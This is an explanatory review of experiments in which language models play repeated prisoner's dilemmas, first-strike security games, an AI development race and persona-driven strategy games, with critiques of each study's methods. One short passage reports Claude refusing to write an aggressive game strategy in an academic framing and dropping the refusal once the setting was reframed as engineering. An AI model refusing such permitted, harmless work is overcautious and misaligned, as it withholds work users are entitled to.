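If both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds, both should defect in round 10, as they would in a single game, because nobody can retaliate afterward. But if both will defect in round 10 whatever happens, defecting in round 9 can't be punished either, so both should defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, rules out cooperation whether the known number of rounds is ten or 100.

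The backward-induction argument for defecting in every round requires each player to be confident that the other reasons the same way. Against a tit-for-tat player in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the best response is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, for 32 points. Cooperating throughout earns 30, and defecting throughout earns 14. A player who thinks the opponent might reciprocate so has a selfish reason to cooperate for most of the game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reviews experiments in which human players typically still cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the final round.

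Affonso gave 25 models a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with neutral action labels and the full history of play. The models played against one another and against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7 percent of the time in every round, which is close to what backward induction predicts. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 percent of the time in round 1 and more than 54 percent through round 9, then never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 started at nearly 100 percent and still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in the last round.

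Gemini 3 Pro's pattern resembles the best response to tit-for-tat. Two players who both follow it are not in equilibrium, since each could gain by defecting one round earlier. Claude's last-round cooperation is harder to explain. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that it may just not apply backward induction. Both explanations predict the same move in this game.

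### Tournaments with an uncertain end

When the end of a match is uncertain, the chance of another round can be compared directly with the 0.5 threshold. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven prisoner's-dilemma tournaments at King's College London and Oxford, and the models made 31,949 decisions. The payoffs were the usual ones. The models were told that the match had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round, so the chance of another round was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25.

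Six of the tournaments started with two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten programs, for a total of 24 players. The programs included tit-for-tat, grim trigger, one that moved at random, and a "Bayesian" one that estimated its opponent's strategy and responded to it. Every player played every other player, and then strategies with above-average scores gained copies, which replaced copies of the other strategies. Each tournament had five such phases.

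The older models were Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer ones Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. In five of the tournaments they cooperated at these rates:

| Models | Chance of another round | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.9 | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| Older | 0.75 | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| Newer | 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Newer | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| Newer | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

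As the threshold predicts, Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly cooperated when the chance of another round was above 0.5 and almost never cooperated when the chance was lower. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the one tournament where the threat of retaliation could not make cooperation worthwhile. By the third phase, GPT-4o mini had no copies left, while Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places.

However, the results match theory less closely than they appear to. Both Gemini models cooperated less when the chance of another round was 0.75 than when it was 0.9, although both values exceed the thresholds for grim trigger and tit-for-tat. The models may cooperate more as another round becomes likelier, rather than switching at a threshold. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) supports this reading with a different game, in which agents choose whether to donate and can gossip about each other. Most models, especially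 reasoning models, cooperated more as the discount factor (the weight on future payoffs, which plays the same role as δ) rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.99. Full cooperation isn't the right target even above the threshold, because some opponents, such as the random player, never reward it.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, and GPT-4o mini made 194 decisions in the tournament where it was eliminated. The gap between 2 and 96 percent is too large to be due to chance, but the final populations could easily differ in a second run.

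### Forgiveness and changing model habits

The tournament results also show how each model reacted to the previous round. The last tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, with a 0.9 chance of another round after each one. All three cooperated more than 92 percent of the time overall, so their differences show mainly after a defection. After cooperating while the opponent defected, Claude cooperated again 62.6 percent of the time, GPT-4o mini 47.3 percent and Gemini 9.1 percent. After defecting while the opponent cooperated, Claude returned to cooperation 64.7 percent of the time, about twice as often as GPT-4o mini and four times as often as Gemini.

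Each model started this tournament with four copies. Gemini finished with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Claude, the most forgiving model, did better than GPT-4o mini, the second most forgiving. Payne and Alloui-Cros call the models' patterns of play "strategic fingerprints" and describe Gemini as ruthless, OpenAI's models as trusting and Claude as the most forgiving.

Later results don't support extending these descriptions to a company's other models, or to the same model in a different setup. In Affonso's tests, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. The rate for Google's models rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o mini appears in both studies, and its 50.3 percent in Affonso's is far below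 the 87 percent or more that Payne and Alloui-Cros measured. Affonso's version had a known last round, neutral labels and different opponents, any of which could explain the gap.

Some models barely respond to repetition. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared games with a fixed partner, who can retaliate, to games in which partners change. People cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with fixed partners and 28.5 percent with changing ones. The largest drop among the models was Gemma's, from 93 to 88 percent. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions. Phi's cooperation rose from 28 to 50 percent when partners changed, though removing the threat of retaliation would be expected to lower it.

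Training for step-by-step reasoning seems to make models more sensitive to betrayal. In *SODE* (2026), reasoning models cooperated much less after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Models trained only to follow instructions reacted weakly, and one Llama model tended to sustain or even increase its cooperation after a betrayal. Because of their sensitivity, the reasoning models tended to end up in mutual defection against an extortionate opponent, but they did well with a generous one.

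### Striking first in a security dilemma

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the victim of a defection can respond in the next round, but a first strike in a military conflict may leave the victim no chance to respond. International-relations scholars call it a security dilemma when states that would all prefer peace still have reason to fear one another. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) turns this into a game in which two agents choose each period between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ends the game.

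The prompt ranked the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma, without giving numbers. Attacking a passive opponent was best, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack and, worst, being attacked while doing nothing. In the baseline condition, the agents didn't know how many periods there would be (the program stopped after ten) and couldn't exchange messages. Three other conditions each changed one feature, by adding a third agent, telling the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting them post public messages.

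Chupilkin ran 20 games per model and condition, 320 in all. The 65 percent conflict rate applies to the baseline only. The rates for individual models follow from the comparisons that he reports:

| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known ten periods | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
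| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

The averages depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Without Claude Sonnet, the baseline rate would be 86.7 percent. The direction of the effects is more reliable, since no model changed in the opposite direction.

Agents that struck first in the baseline mostly did so out of caution. GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which is the maximin reasoning that Jia and colleagues also found. It added that an attack might achieve the best outcome. Claude Sonnet faced the same uncertainty but held back in the first period to test whether cooperation was possible. It later wrote that attacking would trade a continuing series of good outcomes for a single better one. Of the 52 baseline conflicts, 51 began in the first period, before either agent had any evidence about the other.

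When agents know the horizon, they often reason explicitly by backward induction. Gemini worked back from period 10 to period 1 and concluded that it should attack immediately, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period. This argument works if Chupilkin's ranking applies to how the whole game ends, because waiting then leads to mutual attack in the last period. It can fail if agents collect a payoff in every period, because an attack also forfeits all later payoffs. For example, with payoffs of 3.5, 3, 1 and 0, which fit the ranking, attacking a peaceful opponent in period 9 earns 3.5, while waiting earns 3 and then 1 from mutual attack in period 10. Waiting is better in this case, and peace could last until the final period. The prompt doesn't specify which reading is correct, so immediate attack was defensible but not the only rational choice.

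Fewer games had an attack when agents could message each other, but most of the difference appeared in the first period, before any agent had read a message. In that period, 33 games with messaging had an attack, compared with 51 without. The prospect of communicating, or the mention of a message channel in the prompt, must have produced this early reduction. Chupilkin credits messages with helping agents build trust and agree on informal rules. In one game, for example, GPT-5 proposed that either side should announce an attack one period in advance. Messages may have helped keep the peace after the first period, but games without messaging that had no attack in that period almost all stayed peaceful too.

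### Strategies written in advance

A model can also commit to a whole strategy before the game begins. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o then converted each description into a Python program, which lets people inspect a strategy before they use it. The team collected 25 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and prompt style, and had them play 1,000-round matches.

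Neutral strategies were almost the same as cooperative ones. Both usually began by cooperating and then followed something close to tit-for-tat, while aggressive strategies usually began by defecting. Unlike GPT-4o, Claude often compared its running total with the opponent's. Claude also frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy when the story concerned academic researchers who could hide their findings from a colleague, but it stopped refusing when the setting was changed to commercial engineering.

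With the basic prompt, two of GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 points a round against each other. When an aggressive strategy met a cooperative one, it averaged 2.09 and its opponent 1.55, so aggression hurt both sides. Two aggressive strategies averaged 1.81 each, more than the 1.55 a cooperative strategy earned against an aggressive one. Aggression was therefore the best response to aggression, and cooperators could find it hard to enter a population of aggressive players.

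Willis and colleagues tested this with an evolutionary simulation. Twelve players each adopted one of the three attitudes and drew a random strategy of that type for every match. After all players had played each other, the program copied one player, with high scorers more likely to be copied, and the copy replaced a player chosen at random. This continued until only one attitude remained. If attitude had no effect on scores, each attitude's chance of winning would equal its share of the starting population.

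From an equal start, aggression won 14 percent of 100 runs with GPT-4o's strategies and 4 percent with Claude's, both well below the 33 percent expected by chance. When eight of the twelve players started out aggressive, aggression won 66 percent of runs with GPT-4o's strategies, about the chance level, and 36 percent with Claude's.

In another version, each model criticized its own strategy and rewrote it. From an equal start, aggressive strategies then won 16 percent of Claude's runs, up from 4 percent. Willis and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous because it makes aggression more viable. But the revised strategies did better largely because they cooperated more. Two of GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.20 a round after revision, up from 1.81, so a population of "aggressive" agents would also be less hostile than before.

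Accidental moves were a greater threat to cooperation. When the program had a 10 percent chance of reversing each move, aggression won 37 percent of equal-start runs with Claude's revised strategies, slightly more than chance. Willis and colleagues suggest that this noise makes aggression harder to detect, since a defection might be a mistake. The payoffs suggest that retaliation against accidental defections also contributed, by removing most of the advantage of cooperating. Claude's revised cooperative strategies earned 2.86 a round against one another without noise but only 2.05 with it, barely more than the 1.95 of the aggressive ones.

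### Opponents that decide alike

Besides the history of play, an agent may know that its opponent runs on the same model and is therefore likely to make the same choice. Suppose the opponent's choice matches the agent's own with probability s. Under the usual payoffs, cooperating yields 3s on average, and defecting yields s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s. Even in a single round, cooperating is better if s is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

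The argument for cooperating with a copy of oneself is controversial. Standard game theory still recommends defecting, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the opponent's and defecting scores higher whatever the opponent does. Defenders of the argument reply that two copies of one program can't treat their decisions as independent. If they always choose alike, they either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each.

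Models do seem to respond to this kind of similarity. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, 2026) analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and separated the effect of identity from that of correlation. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose decisions were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Some behavior that looked like models recognizing and favoring copies of themselves therefore depended on the expectation that both players would decide alike.

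Other evidence suggests that the calculation above doesn't fully describe the models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score for their similarity to the other player. The score's effect on cooperation varied drastically between models. Gemini, Grok and Qwen-30B cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. They may have treated the missing score as high, or the mention of similarity may itself have prompted them to cooperate. Similarity-based cooperation also became very difficult with more than two players.

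Cuhel and colleagues report that model families also reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be "rational". The word is ambiguous, since it could mean choosing the dominant action or taking the correlation into account. Users can't assume that adding it to a prompt will make an agent more selfish or more cooperative.

### Stated reasons and actual moves

Most of these experiments collected the models' explanations as well as their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros asked for each explanation before the move and had two other language models classify a 10 percent sample. When the chance of another round was 0.25, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148 classified explanations and cooperated in only one of those 146 cases. In that case, it miscalculated the expected length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.33, then argued that cooperation would be worthwhile over several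 rounds. The move fit the mistaken calculation, which is good evidence that the explanation influenced the choice.

Payne and Alloui-Cros go further and argue that the written explanation *is* the decision process. Their own data give reason for doubt. In the same tournament, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75 percent chance that the match would end, then cooperated to build trust. The same consideration led to opposite moves in the two models, so it predicts a move only if one already knows which model is playing. Reasons and moves could also correlate because both come from a tendency that the text doesn't mention. A better test would be to change the explanation and see whether the move changes, which the tournaments didn't do.

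A model's explanation can still reveal a specific mistake. *SODE* found that reasoning models often calculated the expected payoff of a single turn and then defected when cooperation would have earned more over the whole game. From this text, a reader can predict the move and see that the model mistakenly treated a repeated game as a single round.

The models' explanations are less useful for predicting a later change of plan. Affonso found that Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation through round 9, then switched to discussing strategy and defection in round 10. A reader who believed the earlier explanations would have expected cooperation to continue.

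Counts of the reasons models give can also mislead. Chupilkin classified 27.9 percent of baseline explanations as precautionary and 50.8 percent as attempts to cooperate under an unknown horizon, although 65 percent of the games ended in an attack. Much of the mismatch arises because he counted explanations rather than games. A peaceful game of ten periods contributed 20 explanations, while a game that ended in the first period contributed two.

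A model's earlier choices can also help predict its later ones. Cuhel and colleagues used a model's behavior in 5 to 10 test scenarios to predict how it would act in new ones. Their predictions explained 51 percent of the variation in behavior on average, and 70 percent at best.

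## Personas written into the prompt

Different models can play the same game in opposite ways, as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini did when their matches were likely to end soon. An experimenter can also make a single model play in opposite ways by adding a sentence or two to the prompt about who the player is.

### Four kinds of persona

Researchers use the word "persona" for at least four kinds of text. A trait label names a disposition in a word or two, such as "selfish" or "cooperative" in the security games of Proverbio and colleagues. A social role gives the player a job or position, such as industrialist. A demographic identity specifies characteristics such as age or gender, which Jia and colleagues also tested in their 22-model study. A stated intention describes how the player plans to handle a certain kind of choice, such as favoring the bolder option whenever there is a risk.

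Persona prompts differ in how much they leave the model to infer. A stated intention nearly specifies the action. The word "industrialist" doesn't settle whether to pollute in a particular game, so the model has to rely on what it learned about industrialists in training. An age or a gender has no logical connection to most games, so any consistent effect on play would probably come from stereotypes.

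A persona could affect play by changing what the player values. Suppose a "cooperative" persona leads a model to count each point for the other player as w points for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better if w is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better if w is above 1/4. If w is above 2/3, cooperating is therefore the best response, given those values, whatever the other player does.

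A persona could also change what the player expects of others. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) wrote personas for company executives who believed either that rival firms do better through mutual restraint or that they do better only at each other's expense. Such beliefs can determine what a player does in a Stag Hunt, but they shouldn't matter in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If a "cooperative" persona raises cooperation there, changed expectations can't be the whole explanation. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) studied a model's choices and also altered its internal activations. It found that the model's altruism was partly separate from its expectations of others.

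Finally, a persona could change which text the model imitates. Language models learn from text by and about many kinds of people, and an agent might reproduce how a character talks and acts without weighing the payoffs. The effect can extend to arithmetic. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Polignano and colleagues gave an Italian model various identities. The model sometimes came surprisingly close to the correct square root when playing a pirate, and it made the largest errors as the default assistant.

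Changing the payoffs is one way to distinguish these effects. A player whose values have changed should still switch actions when the payoffs shift far enough, while a player that only imitates a character may not.

### A role against the payoffs

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) sets social roles against payoffs in a four-player game. The industrialist pollutes or produces cleanly, the government regulates or doesn't, the activist campaigns or waits, and the citizen supports green products or buys cheap ones. Of the 16 possible outcomes, the one in which all four players take the environmental action is called the Green Transition, and the one in which none do is called the Tragedy of the Commons.

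The researchers wrote 53 scenarios, each with its own payoffs and a matching story. In 41 of them, the Green Transition is a Nash equilibrium and the Tragedy is not, for example because a carbon tax of $200 a ton makes pollution unprofitable. In the other 12, the reverse is true. One of these stories describes a trade embargo that cuts off the parts needed for clean production. In another, about a debt crisis, the industrialist gets between 9.5 and 15 by polluting and at most 3 by producing cleanly, so polluting is a dominant strategy.

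Each scenario ran with and without personas, and with the payoffs hidden or visible. Agents with hidden payoffs had to infer the incentives from the story, while the others also received a table of payoffs for all 16 outcomes. The industrialist's persona described the head of a manufacturing conglomerate who prefers profitability but knows that scandals could bring harsh regulation. The models were Qwen2.5 in two sizes (7 and 32 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small open models from 2024 or earlier. The same model made each of the four decisions in a run separately, without seeing the other three. Each condition had five runs per scenario, for a total of 205 runs of the Green scenarios and 60 of the Tragedy scenarios.

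In the Tragedy scenarios, agents with personas almost never reached an equilibrium. The highest rate was 6.7 percent, for Qwen-7B with hidden payoffs, and none of the four models reached one when payoffs were visible. Without personas and with visible payoffs, Qwen-7B reached an equilibrium in 65 percent of runs and Qwen-32B in 90 percent. Llama and Mistral did not reach one in any condition.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad's breakdown of outcomes supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that personas override explicit incentives. When agents had personas, between 28 and 58 percent of the Tragedy runs, depending on the model, ended in a full Green Transition if the payoffs were hidden, and none did if they were visible. The payoff table therefore changed the choices of agents with personas, but it didn't bring all four players to the Tragedy. A single activist who campaigns regardless of the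 payoffs is enough to prevent that outcome. In one reply that the paper prints, Qwen-7B played the industrialist with a persona and visible payoffs, compared the numbers and polluted.

The paper calls the runs behind the 65 and 90 percent figures Tragedy equilibria, but the breakdown in its appendix shows no full Tragedy among them. Either the runs ended in other equilibria of the same scenarios, or the program that labeled the outcomes made a mistake.

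Another printed reply looks more like imitation. Qwen-7B played the industrialist, with a persona and hidden payoffs, in an economic crisis with 20 percent unemployment. It acknowledged that almost everything in the scenario favored polluting but chose clean production, citing long-term sustainability, ethics and corporate responsibility. Its persona mentioned scandals and regulation, which may explain part of the choice. But the persona also described someone who prefers profits, and it contained nothing about ethics or sustainability. The model may have taken those reasons from the way companies write about themselves.

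### Why play without personas was not simply rational

If personas were the only obstacle to payoff-based play, removing them should never make equilibrium less common. In the Green scenarios, it often did. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached an equilibrium:

| Model | Personas, payoffs hidden | Personas, payoffs visible | No personas, payoffs hidden | No personas, payoffs visible |
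|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 89.3 | 74.6 | 96.1 | 16.6 |
| Qwen-7B | 95.6 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 52.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 50.2 |
| Llama-8B | 100 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 93.2 |

The most striking result is Qwen-32B's fall from 96.1 to 16.6 percent when the payoffs were shown, with no personas in either condition. A player who maximizes payoffs should not do worse when it can see them. Removing personas while the payoffs were visible caused a smaller fall, from 74.6 to 16.6 percent.

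The fall from 96.1 to 16.6 percent exaggerates how much individual choices changed, because one player who deviates is enough to prevent an equilibrium. If all four players act independently and are equally likely to play their part, each player's chance of doing so fell from 99 to 64 percent, which is still a large decline.

The high rates of equilibrium play with hidden payoffs are weak evidence of rationality. In the Green scenarios, the story and the payoffs favor the same actions, so a model can reach equilibrium by choosing whatever sounds environmentally responsible. Choosing that way misses the equilibrium in the Tragedy scenarios. When the payoff table is visible, a model that tries to use it has to work with 64 numbers and a reply limit of 256 tokens. In one reply from a Green scenario, Llama simplified the problem by comparing the average payoff of clean production (10.1) with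 that of polluting (−1.8). This treats the other players as choosing at random, which is level-1 reasoning. It gave the right answer there but could fail wherever the best action depends on what the others will do.

The prompt without personas described the agent as a player in a strategic game and included an instruction to choose based on the payoff information. Qwen's shift could therefore come from removing the persona or from adding this instruction. Testing the effect of personas alone would require including the payoff instruction in both prompts or in neither.

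Manoranjan and Gaikwad did include a persona with such an instruction among the seven wordings they compared. Across the seven, a scenario produced between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes on average. They attribute this variation to the wording, but the statistical test they cite shows only that the models varied by similar amounts, so some of the variation could be chance. The Tragedy results also come from only 12 scenarios, and running the same scenario five times at a low temperature is not much more informative than running it once.

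### Risk personas in an AI development race

Pham and colleagues tested newer models in a repeated game between two companies that are developing AI. In each round, both companies choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe advances a company by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more points in the round. Against a Safe opponent, it earns 2.4 and Safe earns 1. Against an Unsafe opponent, it earns 2 and Safe earns 0.6. The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine on average.

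The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied companies get 50 each. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything, including its earnings from the rounds. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A company that finishes behind keeps its earnings and faces no setback.

In a nine-round race, two companies that always choose Safe end with 59 points each. Two that always choose Unsafe would end with 68 each without setbacks, but the risk of a setback lowers their expected score to 61.2 points at the lowest maximum risk, 27.2 at the middle one and 6.8 at the highest. Mutual restraint is therefore much better when the risk is high, but it is fragile, because a company that chooses Unsafe just once against an opponent that always chooses Safe wins the whole prize. Even at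 the highest maximum risk, that company has only a 10 percent chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points.

The paper's theoretical benchmark, an evolutionary model, predicts Unsafe choices 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 percent of the time at the three risk levels.

#### Comprehension and the human comparison

The team first tested whether Qwen2.5-7B could follow the game, using 685 of its answers. The model recalled the rules correctly 97.4 percent of the time and looked up the payoffs of a single round without error. But it reconstructed the current state of a race in only 37.0 percent of cases, updated the state correctly in 22.2 percent and calculated expected payoffs correctly in 16.7 percent. Qwen2.5-7B was not one of the seven models the team compared with people, so these checks don't show how well those seven understood the race.

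The human data came from 340 people in an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. These participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds, while the seven models' averages ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano was closest to the human average, at 54 percent.

The averages were similar, but the patterns of play differed. An algorithm that grouped similar sequences of moves found eleven patterns, and people used all of them. Claude Opus 5 used only two, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three. The opponent's previous move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model similar to people in this respect. Some of the gap in diversity is unsurprising, because sixty sequences from one model are more like one person playing repeatedly than like a group of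 people. A mixed group of models would be more varied.

#### The effect of the personas

The risk personas had six levels, from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Pham and colleagues adapted them from the Eckel–Grossman scale, a laboratory test in which people choose one of six gambles. The first column of figures in the table compares models over the first five rounds of races without personas. That comparison left out GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. The second column comes from a separate experiment with the personas.

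| Model | Unsafe choices without a persona | Rise from lowest to highest risk persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 50.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 61.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 62.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 71.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 81.6 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 98.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 98.3 points |

A rise of 98.3 points means Terra chose Unsafe at most 1.7 percent of the time with the most cautious persona and at least 98.3 percent of the time with the most risk-seeking one. People's own attitudes to risk had no comparable effect. The human participants took the gamble test for real money before the race, and their choices in it had almost no correlation with how often they chose Unsafe (r = −0.015). Every group of participants, from the most to the least cautious, chose Unsafe between 49 and 62 percent of the time on average.

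In races with three to five players, the personas also affected choices more than a company's position did. Without a persona, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84 to 87 percent of the time, whether it was leading, in the middle or last. With the two most cautious personas, the rate was 3.3 percent or less in every position.

When the maximum risk is 90 percent, choosing Unsafe in every round is hard to justify by expected points alone. If both companies do so, each can expect 6.8 points from a nine-round race. If one of them instead chose Safe once, it would fall behind and lose the prize, but it would avoid the setback and finish with 16.6 points. A player who enjoys risk enough might still prefer a one-in-ten chance of 68 points. The persona may therefore have changed what the model valued, or it may have led the model to stop calculating and act like a daredevil. Testing whether agents with the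 strongest persona still become more careful as the actual risk rises would help to distinguish these explanations. The persona's effect remained large in the three models for which the team controlled for the actual risk.

### Fifty personas in a conquest game

The risk personas directly concern the choice that the race tests. Most personas are less closely related to the game. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) studies whether those personas affect how well an agent plays. It uses PERIL, a game similar to the board game Risk, in which players place armies on a map, attack neighboring regions and try to conquer the whole board.

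The personas were short descriptions of people, such as a retired intelligence officer or a struggling high school student. A language model rated 175,000 of them for qualities such as strategic thinking, military experience and willingness to take risks. The team then selected 50 that differed as much as possible in these ratings.

Before a game, the language model set weights from 0 to 100 for a list of rules of thumb, such as attacking the player with the most regions or attacking only with at least twice the opponent's units. A program then used these weights to score every legal move and drew one at random in proportion to its score, so a move that scored 50 was ten times as likely to be drawn as one that scored 5. This setup tests whether a persona leads to a good plan, but the model cannot adapt the plan during the game.

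Licato and colleagues produced the weights in two ways. In the direct method, the model read the persona and the rules of thumb and assigned the weights. In the other, the model answered a personality inventory as the persona, without seeing the rules of thumb. It rated how true statements such as "I deserve special treatment" were, and each answer added points to some rules and subtracted points from their opposites. For instance, if the model agreed that it preferred to expand into less contested regions, this raised the weight for attacking weak players and lowered the weight for attacking strong ones.

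Each tournament had 1,225 two-player games, after which a system similar to chess ratings ranked the 50 personas. With GPT-4o and the inventory, the rating for strategic thinking correlated with performance at 0.49 in one tournament and 0.40 in another. The direct method gave correlations of 0.08 and 0.05. The inventory correlations for the other three models ranged from 0.21 to 0.57, and Llama 3's were mostly too weak to be statistically significant. Willingness to take risks did not predict GPT-4o's results with either method.

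In one of GPT-4o's inventory tournaments, the persona of a geopolitical strategist came first, and that of a young child laughing at a street performer came last. But persona and skill were only loosely related. The persona of someone with a fear of throwing things away finished fifth, ahead of 45 others.

The paper concludes that strategic personas improve play when an inventory translates them into weights. The tournaments show only that some personas did better than others, because no agent without a persona took part and agents using the two methods never played in the same tournament. The differences could therefore mean that some personas improve play, or only that the childish ones worsen it.

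The inventory also added strategic knowledge. GPT-4 drafted the questions, the researchers edited them, and a fixed key linked each answer to the rules of thumb, so the model only had to judge whether a strategist would agree with a statement. With the direct method, the model had to work out how a strategist would weigh dozens of technical rules, and the persona may have lost its influence at that step.

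Rankings were less repeatable with the inventory, with a correlation of 0.28 between the two GPT-4o tournaments, compared with 0.52 for the direct method. Licato and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Strategic thinking offers a partial explanation. Its correlations with the rankings in the two inventory tournaments would by themselves produce an agreement of only about 0.2 (0.49 × 0.40), so most of the agreement between those tournaments could come from that quality or others related to it. Under the direct method, personas led to differences that persisted between tournaments, but these had little to do with the qualities an outside reader would infer from the descriptions.

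### Checking a persona against behavior

Before using a persona in an experiment, a researcher can measure what it does. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) did this for personas with different attitudes to risk, using Llama-3.3-70B. In each of 120 rounds, an agent chose one of nine locations to forage in. Location L was worth L² points, from 1 to 81, but a predator was more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations, and each attack took away 10 points. The agent had to learn the probabilities of attack from experience.

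From these choices, the team estimated a number θ for each agent's attitude to risk. An agent that believes it will escape attack at a location with probability V values that location at

V × (reward)^θ − (1 − V) × 10^θ.

At θ = 1, this is the expected number of points. At θ = 0.5, a reward of 81 counts as only 9 and the loss of 10 as about 3.2, so large rewards attract the agent much less and it is cautious. An agent with θ above 1 seeks risk. People in the same task averaged 0.74.

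Each of eight personas combined an attitude to risk with a stated intention, and 50 agents used each one:

| Persona, in brief | Average θ |
|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise; take the safe, sure option | 0.00 |
| Risk-taking is generally unwise; lean toward the safer option | 0.00 |
| The highest average payoff is best; weigh gain and loss evenly | 0.33 |
| Take the bolder option only when it pays off on balance | 0.57 |
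| Weigh risk and safety about equally, with no strong intention | 0.70 |
| Risk-taking is generally worthwhile; lean toward the bolder option | 1.40 |
| Moderate risks are generally worthwhile; lean toward the bolder option | 1.43 |
| Taking risks for a larger reward is worthwhile; go for the bold option | 1.46 |

The order of the eight personas is sensible overall, but the steps between them are uneven, which is a good reason to measure their effects before using them. Agents whose persona merely leaned toward safety stayed at location 1 in every round, as did those whose persona avoided risk altogether. θ doubled between "no strong intention" and a lean toward boldness. For their main experiment, Okada and colleagues kept the personas with θ values of 0.33, 0.70 and 1.40 and named them averse, neutral and risky.

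They also compared stated intentions with other kinds of persona, using ten agents per level. Trait labels such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person" covered almost the same range as intentions, from 0.00 to 1.35. Statements based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions such as extraversion, covered only 0.07 to 0.92 and also changed how the agents learned from attacks. A plain label can therefore work as well as an intention when it names the quality the task measures. The comparison involves only one model and one task, and labels such as "selfish" may be more open to interpretation in other games.

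### Is a persona just an instruction?

A skeptic could say that none of this is surprising, because a model prompted to be bold acts boldly, and that it reveals nothing about a stable trait. Pham and colleagues largely agree, describing a risk persona as a strong policy prompt that doesn't show a stable preference. Their comparison with people supports this reading, since the participants brought their own attitudes to risk to the race, while the model received its persona again in every prompt. A closer human equivalent would be to ask people to play the race as daredevils, and they would presumably choose Unsafe more often too.

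However, agents often don't do what the prompt asks, which counts against simple obedience as an explanation. Okada and colleagues' "averse" persona tells the agent to seek the highest average payoff and weigh gains and losses evenly. An agent that followed this accurately would have a θ of about 1, but the measured value was 0.33. When agents with the three chosen personas foraged alone, the averse agents earned the least, at 7.7 points a round compared with 14.7 for the risky persona. The averse agents may have tried to maximize their average payoff and misjudged the probabilities, or the mention of weighing losses may have made them cautious. Either way, the effect depended on how the model handled the instruction and could not have been predicted from the wording alone.

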